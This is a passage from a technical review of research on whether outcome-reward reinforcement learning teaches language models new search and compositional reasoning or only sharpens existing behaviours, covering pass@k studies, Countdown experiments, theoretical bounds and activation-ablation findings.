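Most of these tasks require longer chains of steps rather than search. In the word problems, the solver works out each quantity from earlier ones in an order fixed by the graph. Some problems contain an unknown, but the solver finds it with an equation instead of guessing. Zhang and colleagues report success on 15 operations after pretraining on 10, which shows that outcome reward can extend a procedure but not that it can teach a model to try an approach and abandon it.

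The tower puzzles can be solved without guessing, although they look more like search because eight people can occupy eight floors in 8! = 40,320 ways. Song and colleagues kept only puzzles that a program could solve by elimination, and none of the worked solutions includes a guess that is later retracted. A model could still learn to guess and check.

In the rewriting task, a solver may have to choose between overlapping strings and could choose wrongly. Abdulsalam and colleagues nevertheless measured a shift towards fewer written steps, with several contractions carried out at once. A tight token limit favours this over written search, which needs room for failed attempts. The studies with open data used school and competition mathematics, which may sometimes reward trying another approach, but those researchers tracked accuracy and style, not how often a model switched approach.

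The key-and-hammer game comes closest to the definition of learned search, because the player tries one option, observes the result and uses it to choose the next. It is a very small case, since there are only two candidates, and the game rather than the model lists and checks them. Even in the rare-switch corpora, the player eventually changed tools, so reinforcement learning only had to make an existing behavior happen earlier.

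Some models have been trained from scratch on tasks with a stronger need for search. Shen and colleagues used chess, and Qin and colleagues used Countdown and Sudoku. In the Countdown experiments, however, each model learned either from written searches alone or from direct solutions alone. Future experiments could vary the share of training solutions that make a false start and then backtrack, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the share of timely switches. This could show how rare backtracking can be in the training data before outcome reward fails to make it common.

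## Comparisons of the same model before and after training

Researchers who cannot control a model's pretraining can still compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. They sample both versions many times and look for anything that only the trained model can do. Some conclude that outcome reward only changes how often the model uses solution methods it already had after pretraining, which would mean that any learned search in the trained model comes from pretraining. Others conclude that outcome reward can also build new methods out of simpler skills.

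### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening. They compared base and trained versions of several models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts.

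In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
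| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on the training problems but reduced the number it solved at least once in 256 attempts. On the test problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had failed. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. By contrast, a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities, at least when they come from a stronger model.

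In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in five other models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The team then tried three rounds of training that each began with a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, but the new methods may have come from the teacher's solutions.

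### What pass@k can hide

Luck explained little on GSM8K, but it could matter more on the AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To limit lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. They then read the successful chains of thought for the hardest of these. The base model had a sound chain for five of six problems, and the trained model for four.

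One of the base model's answers printed as correct shows how difficult this judgment is. The problem gives the numbers of people in a town who own various items and asks how many own all four. The model first gets a negative number, notices that this is impossible and tries again. It then reaches a contradiction, tries another approach and gets the right answer, 73. But its last calculation adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer is right partly by luck, because the two errors cancel. The answer also shows written search in a model that had received no reinforcement learning.

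A limited k can cause the opposite mistake, making a solution seem new after training when the base model already produced it, but too rarely for the test to detect. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,024 attempts would miss the solution nine times out of ten, but a training run with 800,000 attempts at similar problems would produce about 80 successes to reinforce.

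A fall in pass@k is also hard to interpret. If training cuts the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%, although the model can still solve the problem. Training often makes answers less varied, which could cause such a drop. Yue and colleagues made their trained models' answers more random to compensate, but recovered only part of the loss.

Their other evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. They found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model and inferred that the base model could already have written them. The test covered only two problems. Averaging can also hide a single improbable but essential step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one token, such as the first word of a decision to backtrack, to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000.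 That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1%, but it makes the base model unlikely to write the answer in any practical number of attempts.

The result of such a comparison also depends on the choice of problems. Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics and code, and the word-problem experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in those domains would produce only sharpening.

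### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that pretraining could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters. One function removes adjacent repeated letters and another appends the string's reverse. Applying them in that order turns *tihess* into *tihes* and then *tihessehit*, while the opposite order gives *tihesehit*.

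The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, using about 116,000 of its own correct answers. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems that combined two functions, hiding the definitions and rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

After reinforcement learning on only pairs of functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies near zero. With supervised training on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems, accuracy on combinations of three never exceeded 2.6%.

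On combinations of five functions, the trained model's pass@k lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve given many attempts, the lead shrank with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that tests on familiar problems had hidden the new skill.

Before this stage, the model ignored one of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and its most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

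This is good evidence of a change in procedure, but the procedure may not have been new to Llama. The first stage trained the model heavily on problems with one function each, which could have taught it to ignore a second function. Reinforcement learning might then have restored an ability to read nested functions, which the model had learned from program code in pretraining. The researchers could have checked this by testing the original model on nested functions with their definitions visible.

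Other groups have had mixed results with similar tasks:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without them it had no effect, even though the model could solve each part.
- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combinations had brought accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.
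- Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write small programs. Reinforcement learning preserved the depth of composition that supervised training had produced but did not increase it.
- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused Yuan and colleagues' functions and found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training substantially improved accuracy across depths.

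The difficulty of the first training problems may explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved, so it earned some rewards from the beginning. *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five parts, which a model that had never combined anything would rarely solve.

The training problems also have to require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that needed two together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a different kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps much less with combined tasks.

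None of these string problems requires search, because the model only has to apply the given functions in order. Yuan and colleagues also tested for transfer to Countdown, using a model that had received supervised training in basic Countdown skills as well. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%, compared with 20% after reinforcement learning on single functions. The gain could come from trying more candidates in each answer or from choosing better ones, and average accuracy does not show which.

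### How sharpening can produce long searches

Setlur and Kumar, in a blog post from Carnegie Mellon University, argue that training can do either, depending on the conditions. In their view, outcome reward mostly sharpens when answers are short (under about 8,000 tokens) and the training problems are narrow, because the easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat what has already worked. In their earlier experiments with outcome reward, models trained on a set of mathematics problems rarely solved any that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts. Models rewarded for useful intermediate steps solved many more.

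They expect a model to discover written search when it can check answers more reliably than it can produce them and has room to do both repeatedly. Outcome reward would then favour answers with more rounds of proposing, checking and revising, and written search would develop from skills that the base model already has but seldom uses in sequence.

A small calculation shows why the two sides can describe the same change differently. Suppose that after each failed candidate, a base model tries another with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. It will write at least twenty candidates, if they all fail, about once in 524,000 answers, because

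0.5^19 ≈ 0.0000019

If training raises the probability of continuing at each step to 0.95, the probability of a twenty-step search rises to 0.95^19, or 38%. Training has only increased the frequency of a choice the base model already made half the time, yet sampling the base model would almost never produce a search this long.

However, a study of Countdown found large gains in pass@k with a training limit of only 1,024 tokens, so the length limit is not a firm rule.

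### Countdown answers as expression trees

That study is *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by Park, Kaur and Arora (2025). They replaced the numbers in each Countdown answer with letters, so that 8 + (2 × 9) / 3 becomes A × B / C + D. They merged expressions that differ only in order or unnecessary brackets, which left 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. Each pattern corresponds to a tree whose root is the last operation carried out.

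Ordinary Countdown datasets contain far more additions than divisions. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from TinyZero's dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared. Park and colleagues therefore generated up to 4,000 puzzles for each pattern. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights only on puzzles with three or four numbers. They then tested the models on puzzles with up to six numbers, with 32 attempts per puzzle.

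| Numbers in puzzle | Average accuracy, 1.5B | Pass@32, 1.5B | Pass@32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% → 100% | 42% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| 4 | 0% → 82% | 0% → 93% | 36% → 98% |
| 5 (not in training) | 0% → 36% | 2% → 68% | 8% → 75% |
| 6 (not in training) | 0% → 10% | 1% → 41% | 2% → 45% |

(The 7B results come from the point in training just before its reward began to decline.)

The base models seem to have guessed roughly at random. Four numbers allow up to 2,304 distinct expressions. Even if five of these reached the target, a solver that tried fifty random expressions per answer would succeed only about 10% of the time. The trained 1.5B model succeeded 82% of the time, so it must have chosen its candidates well. It may have used failed candidates to pick better ones, or learned which expressions suit which numbers. The study measured only final answers, which cannot distinguish between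 these explanations.

The small models often learned abruptly. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct solution earned another 0.9. At first, these models earned only the 0.1 for formatting and stopped writing out their reasoning. Some runs never recovered, but in others the model suddenly began to reason again and its reward climbed. Starting with 16 attempts per puzzle instead of four made recovery more likely for the 1.5B model.

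Training on harder puzzles also helped. The 1.5B model recovered in all three runs that used only four-number puzzles and in none of the three that used only three-number puzzles. Before training, its pass@32 on four-number puzzles rounded to 0%, so a score of zero in a test of this size did not mean that reinforcement learning would fail.

### Writing a pattern and knowing when to use it

Park and colleagues removed A / B + C and 14 related patterns from the training data to test whether a model could learn a pattern without practising it. Six of the related patterns contain A / B + C directly, such as A / B + C + D. The other eight reduce to it after one step. For example, A / B + C × D becomes A / B + C once the solver multiplies the last two numbers.

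They then gave the 1.5B model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle before and after training. The base model used the pattern A / B + C 1,335 times, but only 127 of these were correct solutions to the ten puzzles built from that pattern. After training, it used the pattern 5,705 times, and 5,631 of these were correct solutions to those puzzles. The share of attempts at the ten puzzles that used the pattern correctly rose from about 1% to 55%.

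The base model could already write a division followed by an addition, but it couldn't recognize when that pattern would reach the target. To make 10 from 12, 4 and 7, for instance, a solver has to notice that 12 / 4 gives the 3 that must be added to 7. The pattern (A − B) / C + D is another example. The base model wrote it 11,018 times, with 107 correct uses on the puzzles built from it. The trained model wrote it only 6,358 times, but with 269 correct uses on those puzzles.

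The base model never used three of the removed patterns correctly in its 10,240 attempts at the relevant puzzles. After training, it used them correctly 21, 438 and 619 times. This is some of the strongest evidence against pure sharpening of whole answers.

However, training may still have rewarded the removed patterns, because a puzzle can have more than one solution. With 4, 3 and 2 and the target 5, both 4 + 3 − 2 and 4 / 2 + 3 are correct. A model could therefore earn reward for using the second pattern on a puzzle built from the first, unless the researchers excluded puzzles with such alternative solutions. Park and colleagues consider their results compatible with both sharpening and discovery.

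### Why some expressions need lookahead

The shape of the tree affected how reliably the models used a pattern. Take the balanced expression

(10 + 2) × (5 − 3) = 12 × 2 = 24

A solver can split 24 into 12 × 2 and then make each factor in a single step. Compare it with a right-heavy expression, in which most of the work comes after the main operator:

8 / (3 − 8 / 3) = 8 / (1/3) = 24

Here the model writes "8 /" before it has written the part in brackets. This works only if the remaining numbers, 3, 8 and 3, can make 8 / 24 = 1/3. The model has to work that out beforehand, either in its activations or earlier in its chain of thought. In a left-heavy expression such as (10 − 4 / 2) × 3, the difficult part comes first. By the time the model chooses the last operator, the part in brackets already equals 8, and the model only has to get from 8 to 24.

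When the main operation was division, the trained 1.5B model's final answers were correct 88% of the time for balanced patterns, 77% for left-heavy ones and 61% for right-heavy ones. The 7B model's figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, with large differences between runs.

Park and colleagues tested the lookahead explanation by having a model write each operator before its operands, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). This format made the model commit early in every expression, and the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared. With supervised training on correct expressions without written reasoning, the order on four-number puzzles was the opposite, and the model learned right-heavy patterns first. The difficulty therefore depends on the training method as well as the puzzle.

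### Predicting gains from the base model

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on the starting model, and proposes two measurements to take before training. One is how often the model produces a complete solution, estimated by pass@k. The other is how reliably it performs each required operation when told exactly what to do, scored by its least reliable operation.

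If the model knows the operations and often produces full solutions before training, Qu expects sharpening. If it knows the operations but almost never produces a full solution, it has to learn to combine them, and outcome reward will work only if the model occasionally succeeds. If it lacks an operation, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this on the digit-string task described earlier, with six differently prepared versions of each of three models. A simple rule based on complete solutions is that reinforcement learning helps if pass@64 is above zero. This rule is right for 17 of the 18 versions, and the exception is the Gemma version whose rare early successes came only on training problems.

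A rule based on the separate operations is right for only 13 models. It fails for the two Qwen models that had mastered both operations but never combined them. It also fails for three models that almost always got one operation wrong when asked for it alone, but used it in complete solutions and improved to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the second measurement has not been shown to add anything to the first. The task is also simpler than Countdown because the problem specifies the operations, so the model does not have to search for them.

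### What would count as a new search procedure

To show that outcome reward created a search procedure, a study would first have to show that the trained model searches. Researchers could change a verdict in the model's output, for example from "not 28" to "this works", and see whether it stops trying candidates. They would then have to look for the same behaviour in the base model, using prompts that invite trial and error and about as many samples as the training run used. Finally, they would have to compare the two models at an equal number of candidates tried, to rule out the effect of extra guesses.

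No study discussed so far meets this standard. Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest to showing that a procedure is new, because they knew all the pretraining data and the model's shortcuts also worked at two difficulty levels, both harder than any used in its reinforcement learning. But those shortcuts combine rewriting rules and do not compare alternatives.

Park and colleagues used a task that does require search, but Qwen's pretraining data is unknown and their measures do not show how the model reached its answers. The Mistral model in *SimpleRL-Zoo* remains the best candidate for a model that learned to search in its written output during training, if human labels confirm the increase in backtracking. Even then, its base model may have occasionally backtracked successfully, and those successes could have been enough for outcome reward to reinforce.

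## Proofs about what outcome reward can teach

When a training run fails to produce a behaviour, the experiment alone rarely shows whether a larger budget, another random seed or a better algorithm would have succeeded. A theorem can settle this for every algorithm in a defined class and identify the condition on which success depends. To prove such general results, theorists simplify the model, mostly to transformers with one or two layers or linear models on fixed features. How well the results apply to a pretrained language model depends on which of their assumptions it breaks.

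### The base-model barrier

Suppose that a solution takes N steps, that a model gets each step right with probability one half, and that one wrong step ruins the answer. An attempt then succeeds with probability (1/2)^N, so the expected number of attempts up to the first success is

1 / (1/2)^N = 2^N

That is 1,024 attempts for 10 steps, about a million attempts for 20 and about a trillion for 40. The 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run would include about five successes on a 20-step problem of this kind and almost certainly none on a 40-step problem.

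Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version of this. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each token, and that only this sequence earns the reward. The model computes fixed features of the text, and training changes only the weights on those features. They also assume that some choice of weights scores every correct next token above the other options by a margin γ.

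Under these assumptions, the number of reward queries (checks of an answer) needed to train on a prompt depends on α, the probability that the base model gives the correct response. If α is not tiny, training can raise this probability close to 1 with roughly 1/(αγ²) queries. The likelihood quantile extends this result to all prompts. It is the value of α at a fraction ε from the bottom when the prompts are ranked by α. The number of queries needed to bring the average error below ε is proportional to 1 divided by this quantile, up to a maximum of about k^N.

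For example, suppose the base model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on 90% of prompts and practically no chance on the rest. Reducing the error to 20% takes about 100/γ² queries, because the prompt one fifth of the way up the ranking has an α of 1%. Reducing it to 5% requires solving some of the remaining 10% of prompts, and the number of queries can rise to about k^N.

In the worst case, no algorithm that has only the base model and outcome rewards can do better than this. Better pretraining does not help either, because any method that lifts the likelihood quantile above k^−N needs enough worked examples for ordinary gradient descent alone to reduce the error to about ε.

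Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model, using 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. The post-trained model did better over most of the ranking, but both had an observed success rate of zero at the bottom. This is weak evidence of a barrier, because 64 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.

Two of the assumptions fail for a language model that solves Countdown. First, any text that ends in a valid expression earns the reward, even if it tries several wrong candidates first. The chance of success is the total probability of all these texts, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them. Second, ordinary reinforcement learning also changes the features, so practice on some problems can change how the model represents others. The lower bound is also a worst case, so it shows that some problems are this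 hard but not that Countdown or mathematics is among them. In the key-and-hammer game, where the number of successful groups predicted learning, larger budgets did make rarer behaviours learnable.

### Feedback on each step

A process reward checks after every token whether the response is still correct so far. In the example with probability one half, the model can repeat the first step until it is right, which takes two tries on average, before moving on to the second. Twenty steps then take an average of 40 tries instead of a million. In the theorem, the worst-case number of queries falls from about k^N to about N × k, and the base model only needs a reasonable chance of choosing each next token after a correct beginning.

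Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu simulated this with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options for each token. This allows about 10^192 sequences, while N × k is 4,096. For four of the 32 clusters of prompts, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards left these chances near zero, while training with process rewards raised them.

The proof assumes a perfect checker of partial answers, which is rarely available. In Countdown, a program can easily check the arithmetic of a step, but it has to search the rest of the tree to find out whether the step can still lead to the target.

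A model that checks its own work can supply part of this feedback itself. If it immediately recognizes and redoes each wrong step, it can solve the 20-step problem in about 40 tries within a single answer and earn the outcome reward. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes only one correct text of a fixed length. Written search may therefore make some problems learnable from outcome reward that the barrier appears to rule out.

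### Easy problems in the training mixture

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, and several proofs concern what the easy ones contribute. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that training in stages of increasing difficulty reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, assuming the base model gives similar probabilities to the branches at each point of a reasoning tree. If one success were enough to master a stage, a model that mastered the 20-step example five steps at a time would need about 32 attempts in each of four stages, or about 128 in total.

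*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows that a mixture can have this effect without a schedule. The model receives a starting point and the shuffled links of two separate chains of n points each, and it must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The proof assumes a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax in its attention, trains only the attention weights, and uses exact average gradients instead of samples. It also requires that, before training, the model is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward and sometimes jumps to the other chain.

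If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end and the rest start far away, the model learns to step forward reliably from any starting point, in a time that grows with the square of n. If every problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. An untrained model that starts far away nearly always jumps between chains before it reaches an end. Its answer is then right about half the time whatever steps it took, so the reward carries almost no information about individual steps.

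A model could also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain, mostly backwards, until it reached the end. Training nevertheless leads to the direct route, so on this task outcome reward removes wandering instead of teaching the model to explore.

The same paper tests the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that difficulty. Training on a uniform mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained no problems as hard as the test. The benefit of easy problems matches the theorem, but 52.9% is far from the complete failure the theorem predicts for training on hard problems alone. A pretrained model probably solves some hard problems from the start, a case the theorem does not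 cover.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that the spacing between difficulties also matters. In their task, a model must apply L operations to a starting state in the right order, like following a list of card shuffles. They assume a one-layer transformer that already performs each operation almost perfectly. This skill is frozen, so the model only has to learn which operation comes next. They also assume that wrong sequences almost never reach the right final state.

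Training with outcome reward works for short sequences. Beyond a critical length, the untrained model is right only by chance, and the training signal shrinks exponentially as length grows. Supervised training on the intermediate states still works at these lengths. If the training set includes lengths that are each a moderate multiple of the one before (such as 4, 8, 16 and 32), progress on one length soon makes the next one learnable. With much larger gaps, accuracy on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

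During such a plateau, training on the shorter problems continues to sharpen the model's attention even after the reward on those problems has almost stopped rising. Gradual changes inside the model can therefore cause a sudden jump in accuracy, which may help explain why some small Countdown models learn abruptly. The theorem can't be used to determine how large a gap is too large in practice, because its "large" ratios grow without limit as the number of possible states grows.

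Pretrained models violate the central assumption about skills because they perform single steps imperfectly, and training changes those skills as well as the order in which the model uses them. Both tasks have only one correct next step at each point, so the proofs explain how outcome reward can produce step-by-step reasoning, but not how it can teach a model to choose among alternatives.

### When outcome reward favours the wrong step

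Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, identify the quantity that determines whether training reinforces a given step. They assume a model with a fixed set of skills that selects one at each position of its answer and trains only on successful attempts. For each skill and position, they define

task-advantage ratio = chance of success if the model uses the skill there / chance of success if it does not

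On average, training makes the skill more common at that position if the ratio is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. If the correct skill has a clear advantage at every position, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the answer's length. But in one task, the model must find which of d bits to multiply together, and any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. The correct choice at each position raises the chance of success by only one part in 2^(d−1), so the number of updates needed grows exponentially.

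A poor base model can even reverse the advantage. In the paper's smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, while writing 2, 2 is correct only after the prompt 1. Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability 0.3 at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability 0.3. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Training therefore favours 2, and the model ends up writing 2, 2, which is correct half the time. If the base model writes 1 with probability above one third, it learns to write 1, 1 instead.

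Outcome reward could also discourage backtracking in a model that rarely makes good use of a second attempt. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics results, the ratio for changes of strategy is 0.44, which would suggest that outcome reward discourages them. However, the model in the theorem selects skills by position alone, whereas a language model can respond to what it has already written and may change strategy mainly when an attempt is going wrong.

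### Learning to search a hidden tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof closest to learned search. The agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every node has either k branches or none. The goal is at the end of one branch. The agent observes only which node it is at and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can take one of the branches down or go back up. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal, and repeating an action at the same node ends the attempt.

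The proof assumes a small transformer with two attention heads, the parts that retrieve information from earlier in the sequence. All trainable weights start at zero. Points, actions and labels have representations that do not overlap, and the goal is equally likely to be down any branch. The agent trains first on one-level trees and then, with most of the weights frozen, on two-level trees.

After training, the two heads together produce a depth-first search. One responds to the labels, making the agent more likely to go up at a dead end and less likely to at a junction. The other retrieves the actions the agent has already taken at the current point and makes them less likely. At a junction with three branches, the agent might try the second, reach a dead end and return. It then chooses between the first and third. Once it has tried all three, every downward action has a low score, so it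 goes up.

The agent does not learn all of this in the first stage, because in a tree with one level the goal is always directly below the root, so the agent never has to leave a junction whose branches have all failed. After this stage, its success rate on deeper trees falls by a factor of about k with each extra level. Training on two levels teaches it to leave such junctions, and it then almost always succeeds on trees up to any chosen depth, although greater depths require it to first get closer to perfect on two levels. In a simulation with three branches, the first stage took 1,000 updates and the second 49,600, and the researchers tested the trained agent on trees with up to four levels.

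The base-model barrier does not prevent this learning, because even an untrained agent often succeeds. With three branches and four possible actions, it finds the goal on its first move a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues also consider trees in which some branches are more likely to contain the goal. If the reward shrinks slightly with each move, the best strategy is to try the likelier branches first. Training produced this order in their simulations, but their proof about training covers only trees whose branches are equally likely to contain the goal.

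This is learned search in the full sense, and outcome reward produced it without demonstrations. However, the environment lists the possible moves, labels dead ends and ends the attempt after a repetition. In Countdown, a language model has to generate candidates, calculate their values and recognize repetitions in its own text, and repeating a candidate only uses up some tokens. A pretrained model also starts with many overlapping representations and habits instead of zero weights, and its training rarely begins with the simplest version of the task.

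### Search traces and lookahead

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* examines how many layers a model needs to search a graph when it is given the whole graph and writes down each move. For densely connected graphs with N points, a one-layer model needs a size (heads × width × numerical precision) that grows with N². With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough for a complete depth-first search.

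Further layers provide the lookahead mentioned earlier, 1 + 2^(k−3) steps for k layers. The construction uses the first two layers to record the links and each point's neighbours, and the last layer to choose the move. Each layer in between doubles the distance over which the model can tell whether the target is reachable. With seven layers, four doublings extend the distance from 1 to 16, and the move to the neighbouring point adds one more:

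1 + 2^(7−3) = 1 + 16 = 17 steps

By the same formula, a model with 36 layers could look more than eight billion steps ahead, though training is not guaranteed to find weights that do this. The construction also needs a width that grows with the graph, and it lets tokens attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models cannot do. The right-heavy Countdown expressions that were difficult for trained models need only a few steps of lookahead, so a shortage of layers does not obviously explain the difficulty.

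In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic result, but they assume that one pass through the layers can resolve search trees only up to a depth proportional to the number of layers. Under that assumption, errors on deeper trees are unavoidable, and extra width cannot remove them. They also trained 54 transformers from scratch on written Countdown searches. Deep models beat wide ones by up to 11 percentage points with one older method of encoding word positions, but the gap was below one point with rotary encoding, which many current language models use.

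The training proof in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* uses curated traces instead of rewards. A two-layer model learns to predict the next move in correct depth-first searches of one graph pattern, with every relabelling of its points included. The first layer is fixed, and training changes only what the second layer attends to. The trained model generalizes to all graphs with the same number of points.

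Its two heads have much the same roles as those of the reward-trained agent. One proposes unvisited neighbours and cancels visited ones, while the other proposes a return to the previous point. They are similar partly because the researchers chose small architectures with two heads in both cases. A pretrained model could spread the same functions over many heads or search in another way. The model in this proof learned from complete demonstrations of backtracking, so the proof does not show whether outcome reward alone would have taught it to search the graph.

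## Measurements inside trained models and tests of their written reasoning

The networks in the proofs are small enough that theorists can determine the mechanism from the weights, which nobody can yet do for a whole language model. Researchers instead test whether the failed candidates in a written answer contribute to its solution by altering the model's activations to see what it writes next, or by cutting its reasoning short to see whether its answer changes.

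### How a Countdown model checks a candidate

Lee and colleagues took the model that solved the puzzle with 20, 14 and 40, and examined and altered its activations just before each of its verdicts ("this works" or "not 28").

They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The label was whether the candidate just written reached the target, and accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. This shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model uses it. However, a probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, and adding this direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it had not found or reject one it had.

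The researchers then looked for the parts that produce the verdict. On the last line of the example, the process runs as follows:

1. The model writes the result of its calculation, 28.
2. Certain attention heads look back to the target number in the prompt. When a candidate is correct, 33 of the model's 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target. Nearly all of them are in the first 22 of the 36 layers.
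3. The output of these heads changes the activations in a way that switches on certain units in the second half of the network.
4. Each of these units adds a fixed vector to the activations, which makes words such as "success", "exactly" and "correct" more probable.
5. The model writes "this works" instead of "not 28".

To test this account, Lee and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what stops working. They took 300 answers in which the model had found and accepted a correct solution. With the 33 heads disabled, it almost always rejected the solution. They then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" units and disabled them one at a time. Disabling three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make the model keep writing candidates indefinitely, and most of the "success" units stayed near zero or went negative.

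Disabling the "success" units alone did not change the verdict, partly because the activation function gives inactive units small negative values. An inactive "failure" unit therefore subtracts a little of its vector, which pushes the model towards "success". Disabling both kinds of unit worked better.

This is good causal evidence that the verdicts in the model's text affect what it does next. The outcome of the internal check determines whether the model stops or tries another candidate, as the definition of learned search requires. But checking is only one component of search, and the experiment does not show how the model chooses its candidates or whether a near miss affects the next attempt. Other ways of ranking the heads gave other small sets that also disabled verification when switched off, so Lee and colleagues claim to have found a critical component rather than the full circuit.

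The check is also simple, because the heads only need to match a number in the text with a number in the prompt. Incorrect arithmetic would presumably pass if it gave 28. On most reasoning tasks, the prompt contains nothing so easy to compare against.

Similar parts exist before reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, five worked examples in the trained model's format, it could solve puzzles in the same way. Disabling the 33 heads again made it reject nearly all correct solutions, at least at first, while disabling only the three had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The worked examples showed the base model when to check, so the result does not show whether it would have checked without them.

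In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger general reasoning model, disabling hundreds of attention heads mostly caused temporary mistakes. The model called a correct solution wrong, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. It probably has more than one way to check an answer.

### Backtracking directions in base models

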